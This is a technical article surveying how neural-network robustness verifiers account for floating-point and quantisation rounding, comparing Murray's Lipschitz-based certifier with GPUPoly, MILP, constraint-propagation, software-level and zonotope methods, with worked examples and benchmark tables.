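Murray uses the order-independent summation bound outside the abstract domain. He keeps a certificate for the network in real arithmetic and separately bounds how far the floating-point scores can be from the real-arithmetic scores. Other groups have modelled rounding in an exact solver or verified the network's source code bit by bit. None of these methods needs interval coefficients. They differ from GPUPoly and similar methods in which executions they cover, how much computation they need and how large a network they can handle.

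### A real certificate plus a rounding allowance

Murray's certifier uses the *margin*, the winning label's score minus another label's score. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. In real arithmetic, an input x is therefore robust at distance ε if its margin over every other label is greater than L × ε.

The certifier computes L from the weights, once per network. The *spectral norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and ReLU never moves two points further apart, so multiplying the layers' norms gives a valid L. After that, each check takes little more computation than one run of the network.

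A network in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. Two neighbouring inputs can fall on different sides of a rounding threshold, and the scores then jump by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. A larger L can't repair the certificate, so Murray adds a separate term. Let D_k be a bound on the distance between the floating-point and the real outputs of layer k, valid for every input within ε of x. The input itself has no error, so D_0 = 0, and for a ReLU layer

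D_k = (s_k + κS_k)·D_(k-1) + κS_k·r_(k-1) + u·|b_k|,

plus a negligible term for underflow. Here

- s_k is the spectral norm of the layer's weights;
- S_k is the norm after replacing every weight by its absolute value;
- r_(k-1) is the greatest possible length of the layer's exact input;
- |b_k| is the length of the vector of biases;
- κ is (1 + u)^(n+1) - 1, or about (n + 1)u, for a layer with n inputs.

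The first term carries the old error forward, and the rest accounts for the layer's own rounding error. The formula assumes that nothing overflows, so before each step the certifier uses the previous D to check that no sum in the layer can exceed the largest float.

At the output, the certifier turns the last D into an error bound E on the margin. The final condition is

computed margin at x - Lε - E_centre - E_ball > 0.

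The certifier subtracts rounding error twice because it uses the floating-point margin at x to lower-bound the floating-point margin at another input x'. It subtracts E_centre to bound the real margin at x, then Lε to bound the real margin at x', and finally E_ball to bound the floating-point margin at x'.

### The two bounds on one margin

An invented 32-bit network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no biases. For the hidden layer, s is 1 and S is 6. For the two labels in question, the difference between their rows of output weights has length 1.2, and the sum of the rows' absolute values has length 1.5. The image has length 9.7, and ε is 0.3.

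1. L is 1 × 1.2, so Lε is 0.36.
2. In the hidden layer, κ is 785u, or 4.7 × 10^-5. The deviation is at most κ × 6 × 9.7 = 0.0027 at the image itself. Other inputs in the region have length up to 10, which gives 0.0028.
3. The output layer multiplies these figures by 1.2 and adds about 0.0001 of its own. E_centre is then 0.0034 and E_ball 0.0035.
4. The margin must exceed 0.36 + 0.0069 = 0.3669.

An image with a margin of 0.40 passes. One with a margin of 0.365 passes the real-number check but not the new one.

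Rounding raises the threshold by only 2% in this example. But the rounding allowance grows with the length of the image, while Lε grows with ε, so rounding matters more for long inputs and small perturbations. The ratio of input length to ε is 33 here and 207 for the CIFAR10 network that Murray tested, where the average rounding allowance is slightly larger than the average Lε.

### How many certificates rounding costs

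Murray ran the certifier on six fully connected ReLU networks in 32-bit floats, using the full test set for each. HIGGS is a set of particle physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Network | ε | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified with rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
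| CIFAR10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR10 is 27 percentage points. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses just over one point, so network size isn't the main cause. Width does have some effect, since the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points as Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer.

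For the last column, the certifier also runs the network at x in 64-bit floats, which is possible because a network can be run in any format before deployment. It measures the distance between the two runs at the last hidden layer, and replaces the worst-case D at x with that distance plus the small error bound of the 64-bit run. It also measures the lengths of the activation vectors, adds the most that a perturbation of ε can change them, and uses the results in place of the r values. These changes recover about half of the loss on CIFAR10 and four fifths on HIGGS.

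The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had collected, including the 24 from the doctored MNIST network, and 204 for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR10 from networks he had doctored in the same way. It certifies nothing for the doctored networks at their usual ε, and nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where κ is too large.

The summation bound doesn't depend on the order of additions, so a certificate holds on any machine that rounds to nearest and adds the same products, though the machine-checked proof covers only sequential addition. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces subnormal numbers with 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, and he gives a version of the bound that accounts for this, with an absolute error of 2^-126 per operation. The theory excludes sigmoid and tanh, whose library implementations round, and doesn't model hardware-specific kernels. Winograd convolution would need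 a separate bound. The certifier is an unverified Python program, so a bug could still produce a false certificate.

Each check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Computing the spectral norms used to be the slow part, and took an earlier certifier tens of hours in exact fractions for CIFAR10. Murray computes them in 20 seconds by doing the large matrix products in 64-bit floats and tracking the rounding error. The method uses the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries as an upper bound on the spectral norm. For a matrix of rank 128, this bound is at most 11.3 times too large. To tighten it, the method repeatedly multiplies the matrix's transpose by the matrix, which squares the spectral norm each time. After 12 such steps, it takes the 4,096th root of the final matrix's bound, which reduces a factor of 11.3 to 1.0006.

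### GPUPoly with its rounding terms on and off

The November 2026 revision of Murray's paper also describes how GPUPoly's code handles the network's rounding. The code follows the published rule, moving each product to the next float, and makes no further allowance for the network's additions. According to a comment in the code, the aim is to cover additions in any order, and Murray takes that claim as given.

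As he describes it, GPUPoly has no other error term that could correct the bound for the two-layer network with 1,024 small terms and a bias of 1, so it should fail on that network. This is a prediction based on his reading of the code, not a test result.

Murray then made the comparison of precision that earlier work lacked. He ran the same analyser on the same networks, first ignoring the network's rounding and then including it. At 64 bits, GPUPoly lost no certificates when rounding was included. For 32-bit networks, he used two versions of GPUPoly. The first, its shipped 32-bit mode, also does its own analysis in 32-bit floats, which loosens the bounds further. To separate this effect from that of the network's rounding, Murray modified the 64-bit mode to widen each product by the 32-bit unit roundoff. This second version is not sound because it leaves out most of the error in 32-bit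 additions, and it would prove less if it included all of that error.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each tool both certifies and classifies correctly. The columns for Murray's certifier include the 64-bit measurements.

| Network | Murray, real | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, modified | GPUPoly, shipped 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
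| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

These losses are far larger than we would expect from the calculation for a single neuron with 1,000 inputs. The four networks on which GPUPoly loses most have eight or more hidden layers, and its rounding terms compound from layer to layer.

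The reason is probably the signs of the weights. In Murray's recurrence, an old error is multiplied by about s at each layer, and positive and negative weights can partly cancel it. Only the new rounding error is multiplied by the larger factor S. Interval widths can't cancel, so they can grow by a factor close to S at every layer. With s = 1 and S = 6, as in the invented network, seven more layers would leave an old error about the same size in the recurrence but could multiply an interval width by about 280,000.

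The comparison isn't entirely even. All these networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which suits Murray's certifier. But GPUPoly had the easier task, because it measures distance per pixel and Murray gave it a box that fits inside the region his own certifier had to cover. The modified version of GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor, at least ten times as long as Murray's certifier took on a laptop.

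GPUPoly has handled much larger networks, including convolutional networks with branches that merge and networks with up to 967,000 neurons. The largest network in Murray's tests has 5,120 hidden neurons and about 4.2 million weights. He expects the theory to extend to convolutions and merging branches, but the certifier doesn't support them yet.

### Rounding inside an exact solver

A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space describes a network only crudely. Solvers can be far more precise because they examine the two cases of each ReLU separately, but their own rounding errors have produced false proofs since 2020.

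*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, a verifier co-developed by Liqian Chen, who had built FPPol with Miné and Cousot in 2008. According to Murray, FMIPVerify encloses the floating-point computation in intervals over the real numbers and passes the result to a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Some variables in a MILP must be whole numbers, and a 0-or-1 variable can record whether a ReLU is on.

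The enclosure puts the network's rounding into the constraints, as Miné's error terms do. It is inexact because a solution can use a combination of rounding errors that no actual run produces. Even with a sound encoding, the solver's own rounding can make its result wrong, so the result needs a check like the one FPPol applied to linear programs.

The method has handled only small networks. Murray reports that Yang and colleagues tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of his.

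In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Tsao and Talbot use constraint propagation instead of linear programming. Their solver, JET, runs on graphics processors. It gives every neuron an interval and treats each step of the network as a constraint. Given x = y + z, it can tighten the range of x from y + z, y from x - z, and z from x - y, always with directed rounding. To look for a counterexample, JET assumes that the required property fails and propagates this assumption through the constraints. If an interval becomes empty, that part of the input region contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET tests the midpoint and splits the region in two along its widest input.

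This protects JET against its own rounding but not against the network's. Suppose a 32-bit network computes x = y + z with y = 2^24 and z between 1 and 2, and x must stay above 2^24. JET starts from the negated requirement, x ≤ 2^24, and works backwards to z ≤ 0, which contradicts z ≥ 1. It therefore reports the network as safe, which is correct in real arithmetic. But for z = 1 the machine rounds the sum to 2^24, and the deployed network violates the requirement. JET's guarantee is theoretical soundness because working backwards relies on algebra that does not hold under rounding.

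Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four existing verifiers on nine problems from a 2025 competition, all involving networks with a single hidden layer. They set a five-minute limit and switched off the attacks that verifiers normally run first to find easy counterexamples. αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier based on linear bounds, wrongly reported that two problems with counterexamples were safe when it ran on a CPU, and made the same mistake on one of them when it ran on a GPU. PyRAT's GPU version, which has no rounding protection, got both problems wrong. In its sound CPU mode, PyRAT made no errors but finished only one problem.

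JET found counterexamples for those two problems and ran out of time on the other seven, so it never proved a network safe. Marabou, an older complete verifier, found counterexamples for six without making an error. JET has to split every weighted sum into constraints on three variables each, and Tsao and Talbot suspect that this and the imprecision of intervals limit its performance.

The false "safe" results are worrying, but Tsao and Talbot don't trace them to a particular rounding error, and a programming mistake could have the same effect. They also report that Gurobi, a commercial solver, returned a solution to a system of trigonometric equations that lies about 10^-14 outside the rigorous intervals computed by another program. Solvers of this kind accept much larger violations by design, so the test shows only that their solutions are approximate.

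### Verifying the code itself

A verifier that reproduces each floating-point operation exactly doesn't need bounds on rounding errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a C program and applies verifiers made for ordinary software. Such a verifier can represent every float as bits and every operation as logical formulas, then use a logic solver to check whether any permitted input makes the program violate its specification.

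For the sum 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 in 32-bit floats, this method gives exactly 0 rather than an interval. In the example with x = y + z, it would find the violation at z = 1. A correct proof covers overflow, underflow and cancellation without loss of precision.

It covers them for one program, with one number format and one order of operations. By Szász and colleagues' standard, the proof is practically sound only if the deployed machine performs the same operations in the same order. An optimising compiler or a library such as PyTorch may change these. Murray's bound is much looser, but it doesn't depend on the order of operations.

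Scale is the main obstacle. Multiplying two 32-bit floats involves multiplying two 24-bit numbers, which takes up to 576 one-bit products before any addition or rounding. A single run of a fully connected network with 170,000 weights would need up to 98 million of these products, all in one logical problem. According to Murray, the largest network in the benchmark has 170,000 parameters, fewer than the 216,000 in his smallest network.

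Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without models of the mathematical library, about 11% of all runs gave a correct answer and 3% a wrong one. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also raised 121 false alarms, and another 340 of its runs ended in errors. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the remaining 750 tasks.

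Many of the false alarms seem to come from functions such as the exponential, which the C language leaves to a library. A verifier without the library's code may have to allow for any return value. When the verifiers had code from musl, a widely used C library, CBMC's false alarms dropped from 121 to 25, but errors increased and correct answers fell slightly.

Exact semantics for floats don't guarantee a sound tool. The verifier PeSCo declared 10 unsafe tasks safe, and 27 with the musl code.

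### Rounding to integers

Small devices often run *quantised* networks, which store weights and activations as short integers. These networks use fixed-point arithmetic, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result unless there is overflow. Rounding happens at a known place, after the sum, when the network converts the result back to a short integer and clamps it to the permitted range.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses zonotopes to bound how far a quantized network's outputs can be from those of the original network over the real numbers. The analysis adds at most one new noise symbol per neuron, which covers both rounding and clamping. Noise symbols suit this problem better than they suit floats, because rounding to an integer is off by at most 1/2, whatever the size of the value.

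If a sum x lies between 1.2 and 3.4, for example, the rounded value is x + 0.5ε, with a new symbol ε. Clamping adds a slope. Suppose that x lies between -2 and 3.4, and that the network replaces negative results by 0. The outputs can only be 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rule gives

y = 0.67x + 0.5 + 0.83ε.

DeepZ's rule for an ordinary ReLU on the same range has a noise coefficient of 0.63, so rounding adds 0.2. Treating rounding and clamping as separate steps would add about 0.44 and a second noise symbol. Debbas and colleagues prove that their rule encloses every possible output in the narrowest strip between two parallel lines.

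They can also add constraints, such as y ≥ 0, to cut off impossible parts of the zonotope. Finding the final bounds requires linear programming. The proof holds for exact arithmetic, but the linear programming solver computes in floats, so the bounds must also allow for the analyser's own rounding.

Debbas and colleagues tested 10 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, at three levels of precision from 6 to 10 bits. They compared the zonotopes with the symbolic mode of QEBVerif, an existing tool for quantisation errors. The perturbation is in units of 1/256, and the widths are averages over the networks' outputs.

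| Perturbation | Width, zonotope | Width, with constraints | Width, QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Plain zonotopes took about 2 milliseconds on average, constrained zonotopes 382 and QEBVerif 564. At larger perturbations, the zonotope bounds are a poor measure of quantisation error. At 19 units, they changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although rounding error is far smaller at 10 bits. Most of their width must therefore come from the ReLU relaxation.

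The analysis runs the two networks separately, each with its own noise symbols, and subtracts the results at the end, so variation that both networks share doesn't cancel. Debbas and colleagues tried giving both networks the same input symbols, but this barely changed the average width, presumably because the symbols from the ReLUs stayed separate. Fluctuat avoids this problem by using a separate form for the error.
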